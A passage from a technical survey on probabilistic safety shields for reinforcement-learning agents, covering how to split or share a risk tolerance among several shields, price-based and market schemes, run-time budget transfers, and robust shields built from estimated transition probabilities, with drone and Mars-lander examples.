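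The operator may also rule out some trades between properties because some violations are much worse than others. The passenger-aircraft planner of Ono and colleagues accepts separate limits, such as 1% for missing a trip goal and 0.0001% for entering a storm or no-fly zone. A drone operator can likewise cap the crash budget and let the designer divide the rest freely.

### The rule of equal marginal value

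The following argument comes from the definitions, not from a published source. Let R(ε_1, …, ε_n) be the highest expected reward of any policy that meets these budgets. R never falls when a budget grows, because every policy that meets the smaller budget also meets the larger one.

If policies may randomise, R is also concave, so each further unit of risk adds at most as much reward as the one before. To see this, take two budget vectors ε and ε′ with best policies π and π′. As in the argument that the achievable set is convex, the agent can toss a weighted coin before the run and follow π with probability t and π′ otherwise. This meets the averaged budgets t · ε + (1 − t) · ε′ and gives an expected reward of t · R(ε) + (1 − t) · R(ε′). The best policy for the averaged budgets earns at least this much, so R is concave. The same argument works for the share of unchanged actions if the shield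 tosses the coin.

Now suppose that one more unit of crash budget would bring more reward than one more unit of battery budget. The designer can then move a little risk from the battery to crashes and gain the difference. At the best split no such move helps, so there is a number κ with

∂R/∂ε_i = κ for every property whose budget could still shrink, and ∂R/∂ε_i ≤ κ for the others.

Because R is concave, any split that satisfies this rule is optimal. If the slope of R changes abruptly at the chosen budget, κ only has to lie between the slopes on either side. κ is the extra reward per unit of risk that the agent would gain from a slightly larger global tolerance.

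Suppose the drone has three ways to save time, each of which affects only one property. Its tolerance is 0.05.

| Option | Time saved | Risk | Time saved per 0.01 of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip a charging stop | 1.5 minutes | 0.01 (battery) | 1.5 minutes |
| Fly along a wall | 6 minutes | 0.06 (crash) | 1 minute |
| Cut past the no-fly zone | 1 minute | 0.02 (no-fly zone) | 0.5 minutes |

With risk budgets of 0.03 for crashes, 0.01 for the no-fly zone and 0.01 for the battery, the drone skips the charging stop on every flight and takes each of the other options on half of its flights. It saves 5 minutes on average. The best split moves the no-fly budget to crashes, which gives 0.04, 0 and 0.01. The drone then flies along the wall on two flights out of three and saves 5.5 minutes on average. Another 0.01 of risk would save one more minute if added to the crash budget, half a minute if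 added to the no-fly budget, and nothing if added to the battery budget.

To apply the rule, the designer needs the slopes of R. If the reward adds up over a finite flight, the linear programme that tests whether budgets are achievable can also maximise the reward, and the solver then also returns the slope for each budget. This requires a joint model. Without one, the designer can train the agent under several splits and compare the rewards, or imitate Iterative Risk Allocation. In the second approach, if the trained agent violates a safety rule less often than that rule's budget permits, the designer moves part of the unused risk to a shield whose budget the agent uses up.

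Errors in these estimates reduce only the reward. Under any split that lets the shields act together, each shield stays within its own budget and the budgets add up to Λ. A joint model too rough to guarantee safety can therefore still be good enough for choosing the split.

### Putting a price on risk

The designer can also start from the price and let the split follow from it. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, use this approach, known as a dual method, to plan landings on Mars. They charge the planner a price κ for every time step that it spends in a forbidden state. With the price fixed, the chance constraint disappears, and ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, finds the best policy. As the price rises, the risk of the best policy falls or stays the same,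 so the planner only has to find the right price:

1. Solve the problem at a price of zero. If the risk is within the tolerance, stop.
2. Compute the lowest risk that any policy achieves. If it exceeds the tolerance, no solution exists.
3. Otherwise, take a low price at which the risk is too high and a high price at which it is acceptable.
4. Solve the problem at a price in between and replace one of the two ends. Repeat until the ends are close together, and return the policy for the upper end.

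The same method gives a split for shields. We subtract a penalty κ from the reward for each property violated, and choose κ so that the violation probabilities of the best policy π under this penalty add up to Λ. Any other policy whose violation probabilities add up to Λ or less has an expected penalty no larger than π's. Its expected reward after the penalty is no higher than π's, so its expected reward before the penalty can't be higher either. The values P_π(A_i) are therefore the best budgets. A single κ is enough for any number of properties because they all share the same tolerance.

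The method handled large problems. In the Mars test, the planner used a map of real terrain with four million cells to choose where to aim a lander so that a rover could then visit its science targets with as little driving as possible. With randomly placed targets and a tolerance of 0.1%, the planner needed 16 values of the risk penalty and about three minutes on average.

| Tolerance | Risk of the chosen policy | Expected driving distance |
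|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 metres |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 metres |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 metres |

At this site, reducing the risk a hundredfold lengthened the drive by less than eight metres. In a separate test on a grid with obstacles, the planner calculated risks of 8.70%, 0.95% and 0.09% for tolerances of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The failure probabilities in simulations were 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06%, so adding the risks of the time steps overestimated the total only slightly.

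### When the shield cannot randomise

The second row of the Mars table shows a different kind of loss. The planner was allowed a risk of 0.1% but used less than a sixth of it. Ono, Pavone and colleagues explain that when the penalty on risk rises past about 800, the best landing target switches to a safer science site and the risk drops abruptly. No penalty gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, and the planner can't mix the two policies because it considers only deterministic ones.

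The lander could use up the tolerance by choosing between two policies at random. If it followed the 1% policy with probability 0.086 and the 0.1% policy otherwise, its total risk would be 0.1%, and the expected drive would be 0.6 metres shorter. Ono, Pavone and colleagues' error bound implies that no policy within the tolerance could shorten the expected drive by more than 0.67 metres, so the loss from leaving some of the tolerance unused is negligible in this case.

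If the drone must take each option always or never, it cannot fly along the wall, because that option's risk of 0.06 exceeds the whole tolerance. Its best remaining choice is to skip the charging stop and cut past the no-fly zone, which saves 2.5 minutes instead of 5.5 and leaves 0.02 of the tolerance unused.

The rule of equal marginal value no longer helps either, because R is now a step function with a slope of zero almost everywhere. With the original budgets of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, moving 0.005 from crashes to the no-fly zone changes nothing, while moving 0.01 gains a minute. Small changes in the tolerance can also reverse the split. If the operator raises Λ from 0.05 to 0.06, the drone's best choice is to fly along the wall and take no other risk, so the whole tolerance goes to crashes. Choosing the split is now a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items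 that fits within a weight limit, and no known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind quickly.

If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each property, the designer can round the budgets to a few fixed steps, or buckets, and build the best split one property at a time. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses buckets for the related problem of choosing which AI agents should carry out the successive stages of a task. It represents the stages as a graph in which each edge is an agent and each path from start to finish is a possible team. Every agent has a loss, such as how close its drone comes to an obstacle, and the team's loss is the largest loss of any member. Each team has a lowest loss level that it exceeds with probability at most α, and the aim is to find the team for which this level is smallest.

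Their algorithm divides α into d equal buckets and moves through the graph from the start. For each point and each number of buckets, it records the best way of getting there with that much risk:

1. Consider every agent that leads to this point and every way of dividing the buckets between that agent and the path before it.
2. Run the agent many times and find the loss level that it exceeds with the probability its buckets allow.
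3. Take the larger of this level and the level recorded for the path before it.
4. Keep the combination with the lowest result.

By the union bound, the team stays below the final level with probability at least 1 − α, apart from sampling error. The running time grows quadratically in both the number of buckets and the number of points, whereas the number of possible teams can grow exponentially. If the losses are independent, the method wastes at most α²/2 of the risk in the limit of many samples and buckets, or 0.005 at α = 0.1.

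Shabadi and Alur tested the algorithm on simulated navigation and on tasks in which a player with a limited battery carries boxes. It always found the same team as an exhaustive search. For a path of eight agents at α = 0.1, it assigned budgets of 0.016, 0, 0.010, 0.023, 0.019, 0.011, 0.007 and 0.014, while an even split would have given each agent 0.0125. The loss levels it reported held in about 91% of new runs, close to the 90% required. With only a few buckets, the estimates for the eight agents were poor. In an artificial test with correlated losses, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 and broke down when the losses were fully correlated. Shabadi and Alur's slides for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, *Risk-Aware Agent Compositions*, present the same method and theorem.

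The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. For a graph with nine points, 100 buckets, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the formula for the sampling error gives 0.26, so the theorem bounds the risk at 0.36 instead of 0.1. Shields with known transition probabilities avoid this error because the designer can compute the value of each bucket without sampling.

### Trading risk between agents

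Several agents, such as the four drones in separate corridors, can also share one risk tolerance and shift risk to those with difficult routes. A central planner could find the best split if it knew every drone's options. The drones can also find it themselves if each unit of risk they take carries a penalty.

*Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tatonnement* (Williams and Ono, 2009) describes a scheme called Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation (MIRA). A coordinator announces a price for risk. Each agent plans on its own, choosing how much risk to buy at that price, and reports the amount. The coordinator raises the price if the total exceeds the risk tolerance and lowers it if the total falls short, a process economists call tâtonnement. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2010) searches for the price with Brent's method, a fast root-finding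 procedure that is guaranteed to converge.

The earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 and 4 and a tolerance of 0.02, shows how the market works. Each constraint now belongs to a different vehicle, which minimises its margin plus the price of the risk it buys.

| Price | Risk bought by vehicle 1 | Risk bought by vehicle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0072 | 0.0365 | 0.0437 |
| 97 | 0.0034 | 0.0166 | 0.0200 |
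| 150 | 0.0021 | 0.0100 | 0.0121 |

At a price of 97, the vehicles buy exactly the available risk. Both then gain equally from a little more risk, so the split is the one a central planner would choose. Neither vehicle has to reveal its route or its spread. The scheme requires that the vehicles affect each other only through the shared tolerance and that their demand changes smoothly with the price. If demand jumps, as the lander's did, there may be no price at which the vehicles buy exactly the available risk.

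*Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) adapted the idea to robots that navigate by camera. The robots learn a map of waypoints, with an estimated length and risk for each connection. The planner finds a route for each robot within its own budget, checks for collisions between the routes, and replans one of the robots involved. If a robot has no route within its budget, the planner redivides the shared budget in one of two ways. The greedy scheme gives that robot the least it needs, taking it from robots with budget to spare. The market scheme searches for a price for risk at which the robots' chosen routes fit the total budget.

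They compared the schemes on 1,500 problems with five or ten robots, in a simple two-dimensional map and four simulated indoor scenes. The budgets ranged from the lowest total risk that any plan achieves to the risk of the shortest routes. A fixed even split failed on every problem at every budget, because some robots always needed more than their share. When the planner could redivide the budget, the starting split made almost no difference. At the tightest budget, the greedy scheme's success rate fell to about 75%, and the market scheme did better. Both were close to 100% at slightly larger budgets. At medium and large budgets, the market scheme also found shorter routes. Either scheme may miss a workable split, since the greedy one tries only one transfer and the market one adjusts each budget in small steps.

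The risk in these tests is a learned cost that grows as a robot approaches an obstacle and adds up along the route. Because this cost is not a probability, the shared budget does not limit the probability of a crash. To get such a limit, a designer would have to replace the cost with each robot's violation probability. The planner could add up these probabilities in the same way because of the union bound.

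## Sharing one budget between shields at run time

A split chosen before take-off can suit the average flight and still be wrong for a particular one. If the drone meets no traffic, the risk reserved for getting past traffic goes unused, while another shield may block a useful move because its budget is too small. Transferring risk between shields during the flight can avoid this waste. The bound on the combined risk still holds after such transfers because it depends only on the sum of the levels.

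### The shared rule and its proof

The rule extends the single-budget rule of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. Neither the extension nor its proof comes from a published source. Each shield keeps a level q_i between 0 and 1. The levels add up to Λ at take-off and then change under two conditions.

- Once the run has violated property i, q_i is 1 and stays there.
- The expected sum of the next levels is at most the present sum: Σ_a d(a) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) Σ_i q′_i(a, s′) ≤ Σ_i q_i, where d(a) is the probability with which the agent takes action a.

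One shield's level may therefore rise as long as the others fall enough to offset it. Let T_t be the sum of the levels after t steps, and N_t the number of properties the run has violated by then.

1. T_0 is Λ, and the second condition keeps the average of T_t over all runs from rising. That average is therefore at most Λ at every step.
2. Each violated property adds 1 to T_t, and no level is negative, so N_t ≤ T_t in every run. The average of N_t is therefore at most Λ too.
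3. As t grows, N_t rises to N, the number of properties that the run ever violates. The average of N is therefore at most Λ.
4. That average is the sum of the violation probabilities, so by the union bound the probability of at least one violation is at most Λ as well.

Sharing thus limits the same sum as a fixed split, but it doesn't limit each risk separately. An agent with a total tolerance of 0.05 may use all of it on crashes. To cap the crash risk at 0.03, an operator can give the crash shield a second level that starts at 0.03, follows its own averaging rule and receives no transfers.

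Before each step, the shields can transfer parts of their levels to one another, leaving the sum unchanged. Each shield can then apply the averaging rule to its own level, so the shields do not have to choose every next level jointly. This allows the same choices as the shared condition, because the averages of any acceptable set of next levels, one per shield, add up to no more than the present sum. A transfer can therefore give each shield a level at least as high as its average.

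The proof also holds against an opponent if the sum does not rise in any state the opponent can choose. Sharing then removes the slack that comes from adding up worst cases. In the landing example, separate budgets had to total 0.2 because the helicopter pilot could create a risk of 0.1 for either property. With a shared total of 0.1, the crash shield gets the whole amount if the pilot crosses the drone's path, and the battery shield gets it if the pilot occupies the pad.

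### The drone in traffic

Suppose the tolerance is 0.10 and the drone has two rules, to stay out of the no-fly zone and not to crash. Each shield starts with a budget of 0.05. On half of its flights, the drone meets traffic and can take a shortcut around it, which leads into the no-fly zone with probability 0.10. Later, with or without traffic, it can choose a fast approach to the landing site, which causes a crash with probability 0.10. Every other choice is harmless, and the drone does not randomise its choices.

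If each shield keeps its own 0.05, both block the risky actions they govern, so the drone takes no risk on any flight and uses none of the tolerance.

The shared budget is 0.10 on every flight. In traffic, the zone shield can take over the crash shield's 0.05 and allow the shortcut. If the drone takes the shortcut and stays out of the zone, the remaining budget is 0, because the 0.1 chance of entering the zone used all of it (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10). The shields then block the fast approach. If the drone skips the shortcut or meets no traffic, the crash shield takes over the zone shield's 0.05 and allows the fast approach. The drone can take one of the two options on every flight, and its total risk is 0.10.

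Two shields with a fixed split could also use the whole tolerance if their levels with and without traffic were set before take-off. The zone shield could have a level of 0.10 in traffic and 0 otherwise, and the crash shield the reverse. Each shield's level would still average 0.05. But the crash shield's model would have to include the traffic, and the shields would still block some policies that a shared budget allows.

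| What the drone does | P(zone) | P(crash) | Each shield holds 0.05 | Even split, planned for traffic | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in traffic, fast approach otherwise | 0.05 | 0.05 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Fast approach on every flight | 0 | 0.10 | blocked | blocked | allowed |
| Shortcut in traffic, fast approach on every flight | 0.05 | 0.10 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

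A split of 0 and 0.10 would allow the policy in the second row. Any policy whose violation probabilities add up to at most Λ meets the fixed split that uses those probabilities as its shares. Sharing therefore cannot raise the reward above that of the best fixed split with perfectly planned levels. Its advantage is that the designer does not need to know this split, which depends on the agent and changes as the agent learns.

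Careless transfers break the bound. Suppose the zone shield sets its level to 0.10 in traffic and 0 otherwise, so it has no risk to transfer on a calm flight. If the crash shield still adds the zone shield's original 0.05 to its own level, the levels total 0.10 on calm flights and 0.15 in traffic, which averages 0.125. Refunding risk that the drone has survived is just as unsafe, because a drone that got its 0.10 back after the shortcut could also take the fast approach, as in the last row of the table.

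### The lowest total and how to compute it

The shields need a way to exchange levels, and the exchange must never increase the sum, even if a message is lost. A shield that gives risk away should therefore lower its own level before the other raises its level. A lost message then only wastes some budget.

The total must also be at least M(s), the lowest expected number of violated properties that any policy achieves from state s, counting those already violated. If it is lower, no choice satisfies the rule. The component models alone give only the sum of the separate minimums V_i(s), which may be lower than M(s) because each minimum may require a different policy. At the junction between the two buildings, both V_i are zero, but every mix of the two routes has violation probabilities that add up to 0.2, so M is 0.2. Shields that rely on the V_i would let a drone with a total of 0.10 fly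 there and would then have no action to allow.

Computing M exactly takes a joint model that also records which rules the flight has already broken, but M is a single number for each state, whereas separate budgets need a set of achievable vectors. The optimality result for a single budget also holds here, by the same argument, because the shield allows a policy if the total in each state equals the expected number of violations from there under that policy. With exact values of M, the best policy under the shared rule therefore earns as much as the best policy whose violation probabilities add up to at most Λ.

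As with separate budgets, component models are enough if all the shields share a fallback policy f, whose violation probability for property i from state s is F_i(s). Set F_i to 1 after a violation, and let F(s) be the sum of these values. The system then needs only one common account, which starts at Λ − F(s_0). For each proposed action, every shield reports a charge,

Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · F_i(s′) − F_i(s),

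which is the amount by which the action raises the risk for property i if the drone follows f afterwards. If the account covers the sum of the charges, the system allows the action and subtracts that sum. Otherwise f acts, at a charge of zero. After any number of steps, the average of F equals F(s_0) plus the average of all charges paid, which is at most Λ, and F is never less than the number of violated properties. The bound follows, under the conditions on f and the component models given earlier.

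In the two-leg flight with a single rule and a tolerance of 0.2, the account starts at 0.1. A shortcut on the first leg uses 0.09, and the remaining 0.01 is not enough for another. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues adds up the same differences but weights them by the probability of the route, so it misses risk in other branches. The common account is safe because it leaves out these weights, but the agent can no longer offset more risk in traffic with less risk on calm flights.

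Sharing one budget also makes the choice of fallback matter less than it does with separate budgets. At the junction, F is 0.2 whether f takes the long way, takes the gap or chooses between them at random.

### Published schemes that move risk during a run

The closest published result concerns a single joint constraint. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) studies a controller that replans at every step of a mission and must, with at least a given probability, keep the state within all its limits until the end.

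They first show that, if the controller keeps to one plan, the chance of completing the mission safely stays constant on average, counting failed runs as zero. On a particular run, bad luck can still lead to a state where the chance is much lower. They therefore compare each new plan with the old one from the state the system has reached. The new plan must be at least γ times as likely to succeed as the old one, where γ is at most 1. If the first plan succeeds with probability at least S_0, the whole mission succeeds with probability at least S_0 times the γ from every comparison. The controller always has an acceptable plan, since it can keep the old one.

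The current level is the old plan's remaining risk, and a γ of 1 means the new plan's risk may not exceed it. A drone that had planned to take the shortcut in traffic could switch to the fast approach when the traffic appears, since either option leaves a 0.90 chance of a flight without violations. In effect, the controller moves risk from one rule to another during the flight, although it doesn't keep a separate level for each rule.

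Wang and Gros tested the method on a simulated system with limits on position and velocity. The mission had 11 steps, S_0 was 0.98, and γ was 0.99 at each of the ten updates, which guarantees a success rate of 88.6%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded, so the controller used only about a hundredth of the permitted risk. Each plan had to respect the limits for every disturbance in a large random sample, which by their formula contained about 2,500 disturbances for the first plan. The plans were therefore almost certain to succeed, leaving hardly any risk to move. The result is consistent with the bound but is weak evidence of how much a controller gains from moving risk.

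Re-optimising the split at every step does not by itself limit the risk of a whole mission. The controller in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* re-optimises the split over the next ten steps, but it gives each new plan a fresh tolerance of 0.15 without subtracting the risk the vehicle has already taken. The paper also leaves open whether the controller will always find another plan that meets its constraints.

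*Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) carries unused risk forward within a plan. Its planner builds a tree of possible paths and gives each stretch an even share of the total risk. If a stretch needs less than its share, the planner passes the rest to the stretches that follow it. The sum of the assigned risks stays within the total because the planner assigns them before the vehicle moves. The sum still relies on Boole's inequality, so it can overestimate the actual risk.

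*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a controller that tracks the safety cost an episode has already used and turns the remaining budget into a limit on the next action. The controller can be lenient early on and becomes stricter as costs build up. Its test on each action depends on an accurate cost estimate and an available fallback. To limit crashes, it would have to subtract the risk of each action from the budget, as the common account does, because the actual cost stays at zero until the drone crashes.

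### Where permissiveness is lost

The three ways of limiting the combined risk allow different sets of policies, and each set contains the one before it:

1. policies that keep every P(A_i) within its own budget ε_i;
2. policies whose violation probabilities add up to at most Λ;
3. policies whose probability of at least one violation is at most Λ.

Committing to a split loses the policies that are in set 2 but not in set 1, such as taking the fast approach on every flight. A shared budget can recover some of these policies with component models and a common fallback if Λ is at least F(s_0). Recovering all of them requires the joint model and levels that the agent sets for each next state.

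The union bound excludes the policies that are in set 3 but not in set 2, which break several rules on the same flight. Only a joint shield recovers all of them, and it needs a joint model. For systems with continuous states, an exact solution was long unavailable. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, explain that ordinary dynamic programming requires a sum over steps, and the probability of a safe mission is not such a sum. Their exact method adds a state variable that is a function, which makes the computation much harder. Schmid and colleagues later replaced the function with a single yes-or-no variable. They also showed that an optimal policy only needs to choose randomly between two deterministic policies before the start.

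Another loss affects all three sets and comes from what the shield can observe. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that allows two policies also allows any policy that behaves like one or the other on every possible history. Suppose one policy takes both the shortcut and the fast approach in traffic and no risk on calm flights, and its violation probabilities add up to 0.10. A second policy takes only the fast approach, and only on calm flights, with a risk of 0.05. A shield that allows both also allows a policy that follows the first in traffic and the second on calm flights, which raises the sum to 0.15. This is why, by their theorem, no shield can be safe and also allow every safe policy.

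As with a single budget, the agent can remove this obstacle by declaring its levels in advance. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove under mild assumptions that their shield allows a policy exactly when the policy is safe. The shield applies the averaging rule to the next levels, and the agent may randomly draw an action together with its levels. In the traffic example, the first policy would declare a total of 0.20 for traffic and 0 for calm flights, while the second would declare 0 for traffic and 0.10 for calm flights. Neither declaration allows the combination. The theorem covers one safety rule, but it also applies to a joint shield because "no rule is ever broken" counts as one rule. For a shared budget, the same conclusion follows from the optimality argument above.

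The table compares the three designs using the earlier examples. Its last two rows assume three component models with 1,000 states each.

| | Fixed split | Shared budget | Joint shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities it limits | each P(A_i) | the sum of the P(A_i) | P(at least one violation) |
| Tolerance needed to allow every mix at the junction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tolerance needed when the pilot chooses the threat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
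| Tolerance needed if an unavoidable power failure breaks all three rules on 0.8% of flights | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Protection after a first violation | continues for the other rules | continues for the other rules | ends |
| Values to store with a common fallback | 3,000 | 3,000 | needs the joint model |
| Values to store for the exact design | a set of vectors for each of up to 8 × 10⁹ states | one number for each of up to 8 × 10⁹ states | one number for each of up to 10⁹ states |

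The joint shield is the most permissive, but it offers no protection after a violation, which can encourage an agent to fail on purpose. Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision. Doing nothing has cost 0 and is always unsafe, while acting has cost 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 0.25, the lowest-cost policy acts only half the time and just meets the requirement, although acting every time would double the probability of safety.

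They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. Under the standard method, the robot sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Minimising only the cost of successful deliveries reduced that cost from 21.8 to 19.7.

A shared budget removes part of this incentive. A drone that has strayed into the no-fly zone must still keep its crash risk within the crash shield's level, because a crash would add a second violation to the expected number. But the zone shield's level is then 1, so that shield no longer gives the drone a reason to leave.

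## Adding the risk that the model is wrong

The budgets so far limit the real risk only if the shield uses the true transition probabilities. In practice the designer usually estimates these from data, and an unlucky sample can make a dangerous action look safe. In the two-leg flight with tolerance 0.2, for example, the shortcut's true crash probability is 0.1. If the designer estimates it from 20 test flights, there is a 0.39 probability that at most one crashes, which gives an estimate of 0.05 or lower. With an estimate of 0.05, the shield computes a risk of 0.188 for taking both shortcuts and allows them, although the true risk is 0.271.

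The remedy is to compute an interval for every transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability, called the confidence, is over the data the designer might have drawn, so the chance of drawing a sample that makes at least one interval miss the true value is at most δ.

### From samples to intervals

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from a fixed log of past behaviour. They divide δ evenly over all transitions, which gives each a share δ_T, and put an interval of

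η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

on either side of the estimate, where N is the number of times the log contains that action in that state. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) describes the same even division as the usual procedure. By the union bound, all the intervals are then correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Dividing δ among the unknown transitions has little effect on η, because δ_T appears only inside a logarithm. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, η is 0.016 for a single unknown transition. With 1,000 unknown transitions, each gets a thousandth of δ, but η rises only to 0.025. Halving η, by comparison, takes four times as much data.

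No amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. The wind could push the drone in a direction that it never took in the sample. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has a probability of at least some known minimum. In the second case, once the lower ends of the intervals for the observed next states add up to more than one minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for an unseen transition.

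### Shielding against the worst model

Intervals turn the MDP into a robust MDP, in which an imaginary opponent picks the transition probabilities from the permitted set 𝒫(s, a) at every step. In every state that is not bad, the lowest violation probability satisfies

V(s) = min_a max_{P ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_s′ P(s′) · V(s′).

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues still tracks a budget level, but the averaging rule must now hold for the worst probabilities in the set. If the true probabilities lie in the set, the rule holds for them too, so the violation probability stays within the tolerance during and after training. This soundness result therefore applies to the real system with confidence 1 − δ.

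Wide intervals make the shield strict. If the interval for the shortcut's crash probability reaches up to u, the worst-case risk of a flight with one shortcut is 1 − 0.9 · (1 − u), which is at most 0.2 only if u ≤ 0.111. Even if this were the only unknown probability, with δ = 0.01 and an estimate of exactly 0.1, the formula for η would require about 21,500 test flights before the shield allowed a single shortcut. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution and would require a little over 5,000.

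Against the robust model, the shield loses no reward if the designer computes V exactly. On the true MDP it may lose some, because it also rules out policies that are unsafe only under other models in the set. The proof takes the best safe policy, switches to the safest one after T steps, and mixes in a safer policy just often enough to make up for the model error. With discounted rewards and an exact V, the loss is at most this share of the widest possible range of returns:

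γ^T + (Tη + Δ) / (κ + Tη + Δ).

Here γ is the discount factor, and η is now the largest distance between an action's true probabilities and any others in its set. Δ is the largest difference between the robust and the true V, and κ is the margin by which some policy stays below the tolerance even under the worst model. The designer may choose the T that gives the smallest value.

The margin κ cannot exceed the tolerance, so the bound is weak for small tolerances. At γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.05, the bound falls to a tenth only if η is about 0.00001, even with κ at its maximum and Δ at zero. Reaching that precision would take billions of samples per action.

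The experiments needed far fewer samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two variants each of media streaming, the colour-bomb grid and Pac-Man at a confidence of 0.95, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. They compared robust shields with a shield that knew the true probabilities and one that used point estimates. The point-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety probability at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields met it at every sample size. Their rewards were low with few samples and approached those of the fully informed shield as the number of samples grew. In the version of Pac-Man with slippery moves, they could not build a robust shield from too few samples, because no policy met the tolerance under the worst model.

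These tests are better at exposing the failures of point estimates than at confirming that a risk is small. Four of the six tasks had a tolerance of 0.5, and each evaluation ran 15 episodes. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation.

### Learning the model during training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in a simulator before training starts. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues works without a simulator, using data from the agent's own training runs. It starts with no data, and every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the intervals and recomputes which actions to allow. The designer has to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

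At first the intervals are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe. A strict shield would then block the actions the agent needs to take to narrow the intervals. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick at random from all actions.

In one task, an agent collected rewards near a gravity well. Its final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes without a shield, 3.9% with the adaptive shield, and 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, the agent earned less reward with the adaptive shield (8.3) than with the other shield (19.9).

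None of this bounds the risk of a run, because the shield limits only single decisions and the random steps bypass it. The default method for updating the intervals also gives no confidence level for a finite amount of data. In an aircraft task with a threshold of 5%, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found a mediocre route early and the shield kept it there because the less explored alternatives still had wide intervals. In another task, the riskier of two roads was unsafe in 40.1% of runs, and the shield prevented this only when it looked at least 100 steps ahead.

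Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals with a confidence level, using δ = 0.1, but these need more data and sometimes stayed too wide. The confidence level covers only one set of intervals, so if a designer rebuilds the model ten times at δ = 0.1 each, the chances of failure add up to 1 and the guarantee is empty. The designer can give each rebuild a tenth of δ, or use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, however often the designer looks at the data. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies such sequences to MDPs. Confidence sequences also remain valid when N depends on what the agent has seen, as it does here, whereas the formula for η assumes that N is fixed in advance.

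### Counting model failure once or many times

Let F be the event that the learned set misses the true model. If F does not happen, each shield keeps to its budget. A run with a violation therefore belongs either to F or to the runs that the budgets cover, and

P(at least one violation) ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_n + δ.

One δ term is enough when all the shields use the same learned model, because its failure is a single event. If each shield learns its own model, there are n such events, and the term becomes δ_1 + … + δ_n. With ten shields, δ = 0.01 for each model, and risk budgets that total 0.05, the overall risk bound is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 with a shared model and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 with separate models.

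*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proves the second case in general. If each requirement has a risk bound ε_j at confidence 1 − δ_j, the risk of violating at least one of them is at most the sum of the ε_j, with confidence at least one minus the sum of the δ_j. A shield with exactly known probabilities adds nothing to the sum of the δ_j. The paper also warns that two pieces of evidence based on the same labels count as only one. Likewise, if ten shields agree because they share a model, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

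The sum of the two risks is an average over possible data sets as well as flights. If a thousand drones carry shields built from the same model, the model is wrong for all of them or for none, so δ = 0.01 does not mean that it fails for ten. If the model is wrong, more flights will not average out the error. An operator with a large fleet may therefore want to keep the two risks separate and set δ much lower than the risk budgets.

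Lowering δ takes little extra data. Suppose each of the ten models has 1,000 transitions. Cutting every δ_i from 0.01 to 0.001 brings their sum back to 0.01 and takes only 19% more data for the same precision. A single model with all 10,000 transitions at δ = 0.01 would need the same amount of data, since each transition would get the same share of the risk. A shared model saves data only where several shields use the same transitions, such as the effect of the wind on the drone's position.

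Sharing a model also does not remove the slack that arises when each shield assumes its own worst case. Suppose a gust either causes a crash with probability p or blows the drone off course and empties its battery with probability 0.2 − p, and we know from the data only that p is between 0.05 and 0.15. The crash shield assumes p = 0.15, and the battery shield assumes p = 0.05, so each assumes a risk of 0.15. Their budgets must add up to 0.30, although the total risk is 0.20 for every p. The imaginary opponent who chooses p has the same effect as the helicopter pilot, and a joint shield removes the slack in the same way.

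Learned sensors add more intervals to the model. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) estimates an interval for the probability that a sensor reports each observation in each state. As before, it adds up the probabilities that these intervals miss the true values. It notes that independence would allow a tighter bound, though the gain is as small as it was for independent violations.

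### Small budgets need precise estimates

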